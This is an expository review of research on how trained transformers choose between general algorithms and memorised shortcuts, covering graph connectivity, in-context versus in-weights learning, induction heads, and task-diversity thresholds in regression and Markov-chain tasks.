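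In this paper, a graph's diameter is the largest number of edges on the shortest path between any two connected nodes. Capacity is the largest diameter for which some setting of the weights gets every graph right. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers has a capacity of 3^*L* if its weights are never negative and the graphs have enough nodes. Trained two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on connected pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. Each chain of ten nodes has a diameter of 9, so a two-layer network could have solved it.

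### The algorithmic and heuristic channels

The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, and renumbering them should not change the answer. Ye and colleagues prove that if each layer respects this symmetry and no weight is negative, every block of a layer's weights has the form

$$aI + bJ,$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and *J* is a matrix of ones. Networks trained without this restriction came close to the same form. The *I* part is the algorithmic channel, which combines information only along paths in the graph. The *J* part is the heuristic channel. It ignores paths and scores pairs by their degrees, that is, by how many edges each node has.

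The table compares the two channels in a one-layer network on a graph with a chain of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, and a separate edge between 5 and 6. Each node's degree includes its link to itself.

| Pair of nodes | Connected? | Ways to get there in three steps | Product of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Yes | 6 | 9 |
| 5 and 6 | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | 1 | 4 |
| 2 and 5 | No | 0 | 6 |

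The number of three-step routes is positive for every connected pair and zero for the rest. The product of degrees is higher for the unconnected pair 2 and 5 than for two of the connected pairs, so no cutoff on the product can separate connected from unconnected pairs.

Suppose the whole graph is a single chain of five nodes. Its ends are four edges apart, one more than a one-layer network can reach, so the algorithmic channel gives them a score of zero. The heuristic channel gives them a positive score, which lowers the loss. It also can't raise the loss by giving unconnected pairs a positive score, since every pair in this graph is connected.

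The effect on training depends on the balance between these two kinds of example. As the heuristic channel grows, the average loss changes at a rate proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{unconnected}} D_{ij}\;-\sum_{\text{connected}}\frac{1-\phi_{ij}}{\phi_{ij}}\,D_{ij}\Big].$$

Here *D_ij* is how fast the score for a pair rises, and φ_*ij* is the probability the network assigns to the pair being connected. The first sum penalizes raising the scores of unconnected pairs. The second rewards raising the scores of connected pairs, with more weight on those the network still underestimates. The weight is 9 for a connected pair with a probability of 0.1 and 0.11 for one with a probability of 0.9.

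Early in training, the network underestimates most connected pairs, so both channels grow. In a one-layer network trained on eight-node graphs, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the network assigns high probabilities to connected pairs within its capacity, and these pairs contribute little to the reward. Connected pairs beyond its capacity still contribute a lot, so the outcome depends on how common they are.

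Informally, the theorem is that if the penalty outweighs the reward wherever training converges, the heuristic channel is zero there. The proof covers the simplified transformer with the symmetric weights described above. It assumes that the penalty outweighs the reward and does not derive this from a given share of difficult graphs, so the effect of that share has to be measured.

### Changing the training graphs

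When Ye and colleagues removed all graphs beyond capacity from the training data of a one-layer network, the algorithmic channel accounted for nearly 100% of the squared size of the weights. They then varied the share of graphs beyond capacity and tested the networks on pairs of chains. The networks still got every test graph right when the share was small enough that the algorithmic channel made up more than roughly 90% of the squared size. With more graphs beyond capacity, the heuristic channel grew and accuracy fell.

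Removing too many difficult graphs also caused failures. One-layer networks have a capacity of 3. When the training graphs had diameters of at most 2, the networks learned to solve short chains but not longer ones. When the limit was 4, they began to rely on node degrees. A limit of 3 worked best, because it kept the graphs that required the network's full capacity and excluded those beyond it. With the flip-flop memory, by contrast, adding rare kinds of sequence to the training data helped. Difficult examples seem to encourage the general algorithm only when the network can use that algorithm to solve them.

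Limiting the training graphs to diameters of at most 9 also helped standard two-layer transformers, which then generalised to the pairs of chains and did better on the fully joined groups. These accuracy results don't show that standard transformers contain the two channels in the same form.

In the original experiment, deeper transformers also failed on the chains and groups, even though a three-layer network has a capacity of 27 and a 20-node graph can have a diameter of at most 19. Every training graph was then within the network's capacity, but none required all of it, which may be why the extra layers did not help.

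## In-context learning and in-weights learning

The sorting and graph networks computed each answer from the input. On some tasks, a network can also answer from memory. If a handwritten character always has the label 24 in training, the network can store that association in its weights, which is called in-weights learning. If the input includes another drawing of the character with its label, the network can instead copy that label, which is called in-context learning. In-context learning also works for characters that never appeared in training.

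### The image-label task

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) compared the two strategies using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each character was a class. Each training sequence contained eight labeled drawings followed by one more drawing, the query, and a 12-layer transformer had to predict the query's label.

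Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In some sequences, called bursty, the query's class also appeared three times among the eight examples, so the network could copy the label from them instead. Because another class also appeared three times, the network couldn't succeed just by giving the most common label.

Both strategies give the right answer on a bursty sequence, so Chan and colleagues used separate test sequences to tell them apart. To test in-context learning, they took two characters absent from training, showed four drawings of each, and labelled one character 0 and the other 1 at random. The network can do better than 50% only by using the context. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's class out of the context. The label then has to come from the weights, and a random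 guess is right about once in 1,600 times.

### Data that favour each strategy

A larger share of bursty sequences increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did adding rotated and mirrored characters to reach 12,800. In-context learning also increased when a class could have different labels in different sequences.

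More variation within each class also favoured in-context learning, which surprised the researchers. Showing 20 different drawings of a character instead of one makes it harder both to memorise the character and to match it with an example, but in these experiments it hindered memorisation more.

Most of these changes strengthened one strategy at the expense of the other. The exception was a skewed distribution of classes, in which the class of rank *x* appears with a frequency proportional to *x*^−*s*. At *s* = 1, which is close to the skew of many natural languages, a single network did well on both tests. It recalled the labels of common classes and used the context for new ones, but it never memorised the rare classes.

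The amount of skew affects how much a network gains from memorising common labels. With 1,600 classes and *s* = 1, the ten most common classes make up 37% of the examples and the rarer half of the classes only 9%, so a network can learn the common labels quickly while still making errors on many rare classes. At *s* = 2, the ten most common classes make up 94% of the examples, so memorising their labels removes most of the error.

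Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced the main effects in a much smaller network, with two single-head attention layers followed by a classifier. Reddy proposes that memorisation and in-context learning compete during training, and that whichever develops first leaves less error to drive the other. On this account, more classes and more variation slow memorisation, while more examples of the query's class in the context speed up in-context learning. When some training sequences required memory and others required the context, the same network learned both strategies, so the trade-off does not come from a limit on what the network can represent.

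### The induction head

Reddy found that in-context learning in this network came from an induction head, a mechanism that continues repeated patterns. For example, it predicts C after the sequence A B C A B. Barez and colleagues describe it as a circuit of two attention heads in different layers.

Suppose the context contains a drawing of a character followed by its label, 24, and the query is another drawing of that character. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the label's position attends to the drawing before it. The head copies information about the drawing to the label's position and stores it separately from the label. In the second layer, the induction head compares the query with the information stored at each label. It attends to the label whose stored drawing matches and copies that label, 24, to the query's position, where the classifier reads it.

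Training has difficulty finding this circuit because each part is of little use without the others. In Reddy's simplified model, with *N* drawing–label pairs in the context, let *p* be the strength of attention to the previous token and *m* the strength of matching. The share of the query's attention that goes to the correct label is

$$\frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^p}{e^p+N}.$$

If *m* is zero, changing *p* has no effect. Changing *m* shifts attention, but this barely reduces the loss until the classifier has learned to use the copied label.

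The network gets past this point by learning a cruder strategy, which is to pick at random one of the labels in the context. The context contains only eight of the 32 possible labels, so this raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Learning to do this also teaches the classifier to read labels, and the attention steps then develop abruptly. When every context contained all the labels, the crude strategy no longer helped. Only two of six runs of a simplified network learned to use the context properly, and the full network also became unreliable.

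The evidence that induction heads explain in-context learning is weaker for large models than for small ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) supports this claim for small attention-only models with ablations and direct analysis of the circuit. For large models with feed-forward layers, its evidence suggests that induction heads play some role, but the evidence that they account for most in-context learning is mainly correlational.

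### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. Accuracy on the in-context test rose and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. This is surprising because copying from the context could already solve every training sequence. It is also roughly the reverse of grokking, where the general solution comes last.

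Depth had no consistent effect on the decline of in-context learning, but wider networks reached higher peaks and lost the ability more slowly. When the researchers trained networks on data that allowed only one strategy, extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning. They infer that width reduces competition between the two strategies instead of directly improving the use of context.

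More classes also raised the peak and slowed the decline. More drawings per class raised the peak but made the decline steeper. Skewed frequencies with *s* = 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, while at *s* = 2 in-context learning never appeared. In-context learning also faded when the researchers replaced the drawings with word vectors from LLaMA language models, so the effect isn't specific to images.

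With moderate weight decay, in-context learning lasted until training ended, and in-weights learning appeared and faded instead. Stronger weight decay made in-context learning transient again. Singh, Chan and colleagues conclude that the in-context circuit has the smaller weight norm. If so, weight decay favours the more general solution here for the same reason that Varma and colleagues give for grokking.

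The effect also depended on which layers had weight decay. Applying it only to the attention layers did not stop the decline, but applying it to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder reduced the decline. This fits earlier evidence that feed-forward layers store memorised associations. The study used only two seeds per experiment, although they gave similar results.

### A hybrid of memory and context

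Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the network ends up using a strategy other than simply recalling the labels. They reproduced the rise and decline of in-context learning in a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, trained on 12,800 classes. Each context had two labelled drawings, one of them from the query's class.

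They used four tests. In the examples below, training paired character X with label 24, Y with 25 and Z with 26, and the query is always X.

| Test | Context | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | X–0, Y–1 | The answer 0 requires copying from the context |
| In-weights | Y–25, Z–26 | The answer 24 requires recall without help from the context |
| Context-constrained | Y–24, Z–26 | The answer 24 requires recall, but the label is available in the context |
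| Flip | X–25, Y–24 | 25 indicates copying and 24 indicates recall |

Even after very long training, the network gave the correct label on only 0.08% of in-weights tests, compared with 0.008% for guessing. On the context-constrained test, it chose the correct one of the two available labels 98.7% of the time. The network had therefore learned which label went with each class, but it could use this knowledge only when the label was somewhere in the context. This strategy is called context-constrained in-weights learning. On the flip test, the network first copied from the context and later recalled the trained label, and both strategies were present for a long period in between.

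In the late strategy, second-layer heads attend to the label that belonged to the query's class in training, regardless of which drawing it now follows, and copy it to the output. They also attend to a label and copy it during in-context learning, but the first layer changes. Early in training, first-layer heads bring information about the preceding drawing into each label's position. Later, they attend to the label itself. The researchers believe this turns the label into a representation of its class's typical drawing, but they could not confirm it directly.

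They tested this account by combining weights from different stages of training. With the second layer fixed at its final weights, the first-layer weights from each stage reproduced almost the whole rise and decline of in-context learning. When they instead fixed the first layer at its weights from one stage and used second-layer weights from later stages, the network's behaviour hardly changed.

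### How the hybrid helps in-context learning

As the hybrid slowly develops, it can help in-context learning because the strategies share the second layer. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a network on sequences whose labels changed every time, so that only in-context learning could work. Progress stalled for a long time, but the network learned quickly when they gave it a fixed second layer from a network that had already learned the hybrid strategy.

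That second layer might have been useful only because its network had gone through a phase of in-context learning. To test this, the researchers trained another network on data that allowed the hybrid but not in-context learning. Its second layer also helped, but only if they took it between roughly 10 and 32 million sequences into training. Earlier, it had not developed enough, and later it had probably become too specialised.

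The hybrid seems to help in-context learning much more than the reverse. Preventing the first layer from attending to previous tokens stopped in-context learning but had little effect on the hybrid. Once the hybrid had fully formed, in-context learning did not appear even when the researchers switched to bursty data. Disabling the three first-layer heads that normally supported in-context learning only delayed it slightly, which ruled out one explanation based on lucky starting weights.

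The researchers summarise these interactions in a small mathematical model:

$$\begin{aligned}L ={}& \big(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\big)\\&\times\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.\end{aligned}$$

Each letter is a vector learned during training, and the star marks its target value. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when all its vectors are right. Both strategies need *b* and *c*, which represent the second layer. In-context learning also needs *a*, while the hybrid needs *d*. The last term equals α‖*a*‖²‖*d*‖², which penalises the network for keeping both *a* and *d*. In the simulations, *d* has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20 each, so the hybrid takes longer to learn.

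The loss includes the hybrid's error multiplied by a factor, which is the error of in-context learning plus μ. Once in-context learning works, this factor falls to about μ, leaving only weak pressure to learn *d*. As *d* slowly develops, the competition term pushes *a* towards zero. The loss can reach zero this way, but not with in-context learning alone.

With μ = 0.1, in-context learning appeared and then faded in most simulations, although some never got past the initial plateau. With μ = 0, both strategies can reduce the loss to zero, so the faster one stays. The model also showed a brief setback in the hybrid's development, which the researchers then found in the transformer. But they set the final preference themselves by choosing μ, so the model cannot explain where that preference comes from.

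### Making in-context learning last

One possible reason training favours the hybrid is that it connects a query to a label that never changes, whereas in-context learning must match the query to a different drawing of the same character. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues removed this disadvantage by making the relevant drawing in the context identical to the query. Each class still had 20 drawings, so memorising the labels was no easier.

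In-context learning then lasted for the rest of training, with the network still copying from the context on the flip test. With the same change, in-context learning also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer similar to those of 2023. This evidence is weaker because in-context learning had not completely faded in the comparison run either.

This result may also explain the mixed effect of adding more drawings per class. Greater variety slows memorisation, so in-context learning has more time to reach a higher peak. But it also makes matching less reliable, which would increase the hybrid's final advantage and could steepen the decline.

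These conclusions are limited because the small transformer had no feed-forward layers. When the researchers included those layers and used only five drawings per class, in-context learning faded and then returned, so they make no claims about the final state of such networks.

### Learning speed and final preference

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, attribute the outcome to how fast each strategy develops. Their task has *K* items, each a random vector with one of two labels. The context contains *N* labelled items, including an exact copy of the query. Each item shares a token with its label, so a single attention layer can find the match. With *N* = 100, one-layer transformers memorised the labels when *K* was well below about 10,000 and used the context when *K* was well above that.

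Larger datasets might simply have exceeded the network's memory. But in separate experiments with 500 to 50,000 items, the feed-forward part could memorise the labels and only took longer for larger datasets. The researchers therefore modelled the outcome as a race between that part, which memorises, and the attention head, which copies. If β is the strength of the head's matching and *w* the weight on the label it copies, then early in training

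$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}(e^\beta-c_2w), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}we^\beta.$$

Here *c*₁ is the average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label, and *c*₂ is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on memorisation. *c*₁ starts at about one half and falls towards zero as the network memorises the labels, which slows the growth of in-context learning. If memorisation finishes first, in-context learning never develops.

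For small starting values, and without memorisation, in-context learning takes a time proportional to *N*e^−β₀, where *N* is the context length and β₀ is the starting value of β. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that induction heads emerge more slowly with longer contexts. Nguyen and Reddy found that the time needed for memorisation grew roughly as *K*^0.7, where *K* is the number of items. If the two times are set equal, the threshold for *K* should grow as *N*^1.43, and they measured an exponent of 1.41. Doubling the context length therefore raises the number of items needed by a factor of about 2.7.

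The model also explains why the seed matters near the threshold. A small change in β₀ changes the time needed for in-context learning, which can decide whether memorisation finishes first. In about 250 runs near the threshold, most networks either learned to use the context early or never did. As in Reddy's earlier work, it also helped that networks could gain from a crude cue, which label was more common in the context. When every context contained equal numbers of the two labels, far fewer runs learned to use the context.

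The speed account explains less about why in-context learning fades. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, memorisation continues slowly after the network has learned to use the context. Eventually so little error remains that a penalty on *w* outweighs the benefit of copying. Nguyen and Reddy reproduced the decline by regularising the attention head more heavily than the feed-forward part. Their theory predicts that in-context learning lasts if there is no penalty on *w*, but Singh, Chan and colleagues saw it fade without any regularisation.

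A difference between the tasks could explain the disagreement. Nguyen and Reddy always included an exact copy of the query in the context, the condition that made in-context learning persist in the 2025 experiments. Reddy's earlier task had very little variation within classes, and in-context learning did not fade there either. Nobody has directly tested whether exact matching explains the disagreement, and the studies also used different networks.

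Learning speed therefore seems to determine which strategy appears first, and the final preference determines whether it lasts. A prediction about which strategy training selects has to specify when training ends. Capacity may still matter in other settings, and *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) argues that the contest can look like a race between strategies in some settings and like the effect of limited capacity in others.

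### Evidence from language models

Language models use both memory and context. The studies of transience did not test whether the balance between the two shifts in the same way when models train on natural text. Singh, Chan and colleagues suggest that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of natural language may delay the loss of in-context learning beyond the usual length of training.

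Language models show a division similar to the one Chan and colleagues found with skewed classes. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that when stored knowledge conflicts with the prompt, models rely on memory for facts they are confident about and on the prompt for less familiar ones. This resembles memorising common classes and using the context for rare ones, but similar behaviour doesn't show that the underlying circuits are the same.

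*Contrast Matters* (2026) gives more direct evidence about training, from language models fine-tuned with examples in their input. When the examples were chosen at random, in-context learning declined quickly during fine-tuning. This is less surprising than the 2023 decline, because random examples help little with the target, whereas the bursty sequences always contained the answer. Examples similar to the target reduced in-weights learning, as burstiness did in the image-label task, but they also led to more blind copying, in which the model repeats an answer from the context even when it belongs to a different example.

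## Task diversity: memorising the training tasks or learning the general method

In the image-label task, a network could answer from memory or from the context. A network can also combine the two by storing a set of tasks in its weights and using the context to work out which one it faces. To study this, researchers draw *K* tasks at random from a large family, where *K* is the task diversity, and generate each training sequence from one of them. The sequences are new every time, so the network cannot memorise them, but it can either memorise the *K* tasks or learn a general method that works for any task in the family. Researchers test the network on new tasks to find out which strategy it uses.

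### Two predictors for linear regression

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers on a problem where the best version of each strategy has an exact formula. Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients, *w*, drawn from a normal distribution. A sequence contains 16 examples, each with an input *x* and an output *y* = *w*·*x* plus random noise of variance σ² = 0.25. The network predicts each *y* from its *x* and the earlier examples.

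Both strategies estimate *w* from the earlier examples and apply the estimate to the new *x*. A predictor that knows the *K* training tasks averages their coefficients, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples. A predictor that allows for any task in the family uses ridge regression, which finds the best-fitting coefficients with a slight pull towards zero:

$$\hat w_{\text{finite}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

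Here *E_i* is the total squared error of training task *i* on the examples. The rows of *X* are the inputs, and *y* lists the outputs. Each formula is Bayes-optimal, meaning no predictor has a lower average error if the formula's assumption about the possible tasks is true. The finite-set predictor is therefore the best possible on the training tasks.

Suppose there is only one coefficient, a slope, and the two training tasks have slopes 1 and −1. The context contains one example, *x* = 1 and *y* = 1.5. The squared errors are 0.25 for slope 1 and 6.25 for slope −1, so their weights are e^−0.5 = 0.61 and e^−12.5 = 0.000004. The finite-set estimate is 1.00. The ridge estimate is 1.5/1.25 = 1.20. It is higher because ridge regression does not restrict the slope to 1 or −1, so it does not remove all of the noise, which makes up a third of the 1.5.

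| True slope | Examples (*x*, *y*) | Finite-set estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training task) | (1, 1.5) | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 2 (new task) | (1, 2) | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 2 (new task) | (1, 2) four times | 1.00 | 1.88 |

The finite-set predictor needs fewer examples on a training task, but on the new task more examples don't help it.

### The diversity threshold in regression

With up to about 64 training tasks, the eight-layer transformers of Raventós and colleagues performed like the finite-set predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The finite-set predictor also approaches ridge regression as *K* grows, because the training tasks cover more of the possibilities, but the transformers approached it at a much smaller *K*. Imprecise memorisation doesn't explain the result, because the transformers also did better on new tasks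 than a predictor that treats each training task as the centre of a cloud of similar ones.

The researchers define the diversity threshold as the number of training tasks at which the effect of more training data changes. Below the threshold, more sequences per task eventually make the network behave more like the finite-set predictor. Above it, they make the network behave more like ridge regression, even though the finite-set predictor has a lower training loss. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for the eight-layer network and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller one. Training the smaller network four times as long did not change its threshold.

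The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 coefficients to 2¹⁶ with 32. This growth is slow compared with the number of tasks needed to cover the possibilities, which rises exponentially. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, which agrees with its effect in the image-label task, but also made the predictions less accurate.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute that networks above the threshold keep the general solution for good. They argue that distance from ridge regression alone can mislead, because a network can move closer to both predictors at once. They therefore use a relative distance,

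$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right),$$

where *h* is the network, *G* the generalising predictor, *M* the memorising one and *d* the difference between their outputs. The value is 0 for a network identical to *G* and 1 for one identical to *M*. In their regression runs, this number continued to rise even while the network was still approaching ridge regression, so they expect memorisation to win eventually.

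The runs they single out had 256 and 512 tasks, far below both thresholds that Raventós and colleagues measured. The networks and noise levels also differed, so these runs do not settle what happens above those thresholds.

### Four strategies for Markov chains

Regression has one natural general method, but other tasks have several. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and a transition matrix *T*, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another. They varied the number of training chains from 4 to 2,048.

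A network can memorise the chains or estimate the probabilities from the context alone. In either case, it can use one-point statistics, which count how often each state occurs, or two-point statistics, which count how often one state follows another. These choices give four strategies. If the current state is *a*, a memorising strategy predicts state *b* with probability

$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{\sum_i \mathcal L_i\,T_i(a,b)}{\sum_i \mathcal L_i},$$

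where ℒ_*i* measures how well chain *i* fits the context. The one-point version multiplies the long-run frequencies of the observed states in chain *i*, and the two-point version multiplies the probabilities of the observed transitions. The generalising strategies use

$$P_{\text{one-point}}(b)=\frac{n_b}{n}, \qquad P_{\text{two-point}}(b\mid a)=\frac{1+n_{ab}}{C+n_a}.$$

Here *n_b* is the number of times *b* occurs among *n* states, *n_ab* is the number of moves from *a* to *b*, *n_a* is the number of moves out of *a*, and *C* is the number of possible states.

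For example, suppose two training chains have states A and B. One repeats the current state 90% of the time, and the other switches 90% of the time. The context is AAAAABBBBB.

| Strategy | Calculation | Probability that B is next |
|---|---|---|
| One-point generalising | Five of the ten states are B | 0.50 |
| Two-point generalising | (1 + 4)/(2 + 4) | 0.83 |
| One-point memorising | Both chains spend half their time in B, so the average is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 | 0.50 |
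| Two-point memorising | The repeating chain fits 4.8 million times better | 0.90 |

Two-point memorising gives the best prediction when the context comes from a training chain. On a new chain that repeats 60% of the time, it would still predict about 0.90, while two-point generalising would approach 0.60 as the context grew.

Park and colleagues used two tests to identify which strategy a network was using. In the first, they shuffled the context, which destroys the two-point statistics but keeps the one-point statistics, so the predictions change only if the network uses two-point statistics. In the second, they gave the network a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to a fresh random set. Each strategy dominated for some combinations of *K* and training time. A weighted mixture of the four strategies nearly matched the networks' outputs,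 and weights fitted on training chains also predicted how performance on new chains changed.

With 64 chains, the dominant strategy was first one-point generalising, then two-point generalising. After about 1,000 steps, it slowly changed to two-point memorising. Performance on new chains declined as this happened, as it did when in-context learning faded in the image-label task.

The outcome also depended on how easy each strategy was to learn. When the researchers included the latest transition in each token, the one-point memorising phase disappeared, presumably because the network no longer had to collect pairs of states through attention. A two-state chain has only two independent probabilities to memorise, compared with 90 for a ten-state chain, and with two states, two-point generalising almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

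### The circuits behind the four strategies

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* uses almost the same task to find the circuit for each strategy. The researchers replaced the information on one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed.

- In one-point generalising, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence. The first feed-forward layer turns the resulting frequencies into a prediction, and the current state plays almost no role.
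- One-point memorising starts with the same average. The feed-forward layers combine it with the current state to retrieve a stored transition matrix.
- Two-point generalising uses an induction head, which here averages the states that followed every earlier occurrence of the current state.
- Two-point memorising uses a circuit that the researchers call a task recognition head.

Like an induction head, the task recognition head begins by recording the previous state at each position. The first feed-forward layer then turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. The second feed-forward layer, ψ, combines the average with the current state *s_n* to make the prediction:

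$$\varphi=\frac1n\sum_i\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i), \qquad \hat\pi=\psi(s_n,\varphi).$$

The average φ is called the task vector. The function λ must be nonlinear, because a linear one would add separate contributions from the two states, leaving only one-point statistics in the average. When the researchers copied the task vector from a sequence from chain B into a sequence from chain A, the network made predictions for chain B. Linear probes suggest that the vector represents which training chain is likely rather than the transition frequencies.

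However, a task recognition head can also generalise. A simplified network was built with this circuit but could not form an induction head. When it was trained on very many chains and its task vector had about 100 entries or more, enough for all the probabilities in a ten-state chain, its performance approached that of the best two-point generalising predictor. A network with a task recognition head has therefore not necessarily memorised its tasks.

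### Why the induction head appears suddenly

An induction head forms slowly at first because its two parts are of little use separately, as Reddy's model showed. In this task, small regularities in the data help training develop both parts. Let δ be the strength of attention to the previous state in the first layer, and β the strength of matching in the second. In random chains, the state just before the current one is slightly more likely than average to come next, which favours a positive δ. A state that often follows the current one also tends to have more copies of the current state somewhere before it, which favours a positive β. In a simplified transformer, the early growth is approximately

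$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F}{3N},$$

where *N* is the sequence length, *H_N* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*, and *I* and *F* are positive constants that depend on the chains. Once both strengths are large enough, the loss falls abruptly.

One experiment tested this by resampling the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removes the direct push on δ. As predicted, δ then grew in proportion to *t*² instead of *t*. The theory also predicts that the induction head takes a time proportional to *N*/log *N* to form, and experiments with the simplified network and a reduced transformer matched this prediction. The theory does not account for some more sophisticated optimizers and ways of encoding position.

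### Two thresholds with different causes

The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorisation takes longer with more chains. This difference produces the first threshold, *K*₁*, at about 94 chains. Above a second threshold, *K*₂*, the general solution should last indefinitely.

| Training chains | Order of the strategies |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | One-point generalising, one-point memorising, two-point memorising |
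| About 94 to 7,000 | One-point generalising, two-point generalising, two-point memorising |
| More than about 7,000 (extrapolated) | One-point generalising, two-point generalising |

At *K*₁*, the outcome depends on which circuit develops first. The network's prediction can be modelled as a mixture, ϑ*p_a* + (1 − ϑ)*p_b*, of the predictions of two circuits. Training increases ϑ when circuit *a* gives the correct state a higher probability than circuit *b* does. A larger ϑ strengthens the gradient to circuit *a* and weakens the gradient to *b*, so a small early lead can grow until one circuit determines the whole prediction. Across 64 random seeds, networks trained on 94 chains either formed the induction head early or did not form it within 50,000 steps.

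Two interventions support this explanation. In one, the researchers slowed the learning of the previous-state attention that the induction head needs, without changing what the network could compute. This roughly doubled *K*₁*. In the other, they sped up memorisation by giving the second feed-forward layer the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence, which increased *K*₁* about tenfold. The first intervention is the cleaner test of learning speed, since the second also gives the network extra information.

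The evidence about *K*₂* is less direct. Between the two thresholds, the general solution lasts for a time roughly proportional to (*K*₂* − *K*)^−2. Fitting this formula puts *K*₂* at about 7,000, while extrapolating the share of chains that the network memorises puts it at about 5,000. Neither method shows that a network above the threshold would never memorise, and the researchers acknowledge that it still could with longer training.

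The paper attributes *K*₂* to limited capacity. In the simplified network with only a task recognition head, the corresponding threshold rose roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to about 100 entries. Removing one hidden layer from the second feed-forward part cut the threshold tenfold, but changing the depth of the first made little difference. The main limit therefore seems to be how many transition matrices the network can retrieve from the task vector, not how well it can identify the chain.

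In regression, the diversity threshold is closer in meaning to *K*₂*, which separates networks that drift towards memorisation from those that apparently do not. The race between learning speeds that Nguyen and Reddy studied corresponds to *K*₁*. Since the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 70 here, anyone who claims that a dataset is diverse enough for the general solution has to specify whether that solution only appears or also lasts.

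### Strategy choice as posterior odds

Wurgaft and colleagues propose a single formula for the balance between the memorising predictor *M* and the generalising predictor *G*. They treat training as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. At the start, the simpler predictor has the advantage, but evidence accumulates for the one that fits the data better. After *t* training steps, the logarithm of the posterior odds in favour of *M* is

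$$\eta=\gamma t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln2\,\big(C_M^\beta-C_G^\beta\big).$$

Δ*L* is the average loss of *G* minus that of *M* on the training tasks. *C_M* and *C_G* are estimates of each predictor's complexity in bits, which the researchers obtained by compressing its computer code and stored data. *M* has to store all *K* tasks, so its complexity grows with task diversity. The predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors:

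$$h=P_M M+(1-P_M)G, \qquad P_M=\frac1{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

The formula has three fitted parameters. α accounts for networks learning less from each example than an ideal Bayesian learner would, β adjusts the penalty for complexity, and γ sets the weight of the evidence. The trade-off between fit and complexity resembles a two-part description length, except that fit gets more weight as training continues.

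With invented values of α = 0.5, γ = 1, Δ*L* = 0.1 and a complexity term of 20, η = 0.1√*t* − 20, so the crossover, where η = 0, comes after 40,000 steps. The weight of the memorising predictor rises from 27% after 36,100 steps to 73% after 44,100, so the change is fairly sudden even though the evidence accumulates smoothly. If the complexity term doubled, reaching the crossover would take four times as many steps. Adding tasks also tends to reduce Δ*L*, which delays the crossover further.

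Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, on classification of noisy items, and on predicting the next ball from one of *K* urns with different mixtures of colours. They covered 72 combinations of task and network settings, with 11 training runs for each. The average scores were an R² of 0.97 for regression, an agreement of 0.92 for classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns.

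The researchers fitted the parameters to 80% of the combinations of training time and *K*, and held out the rest. They describe the predictions for the held-out conditions as almost perfect too, but the average scores combine held-out and fitted conditions. The held-out conditions also came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so they probably test interpolation more than extrapolation.

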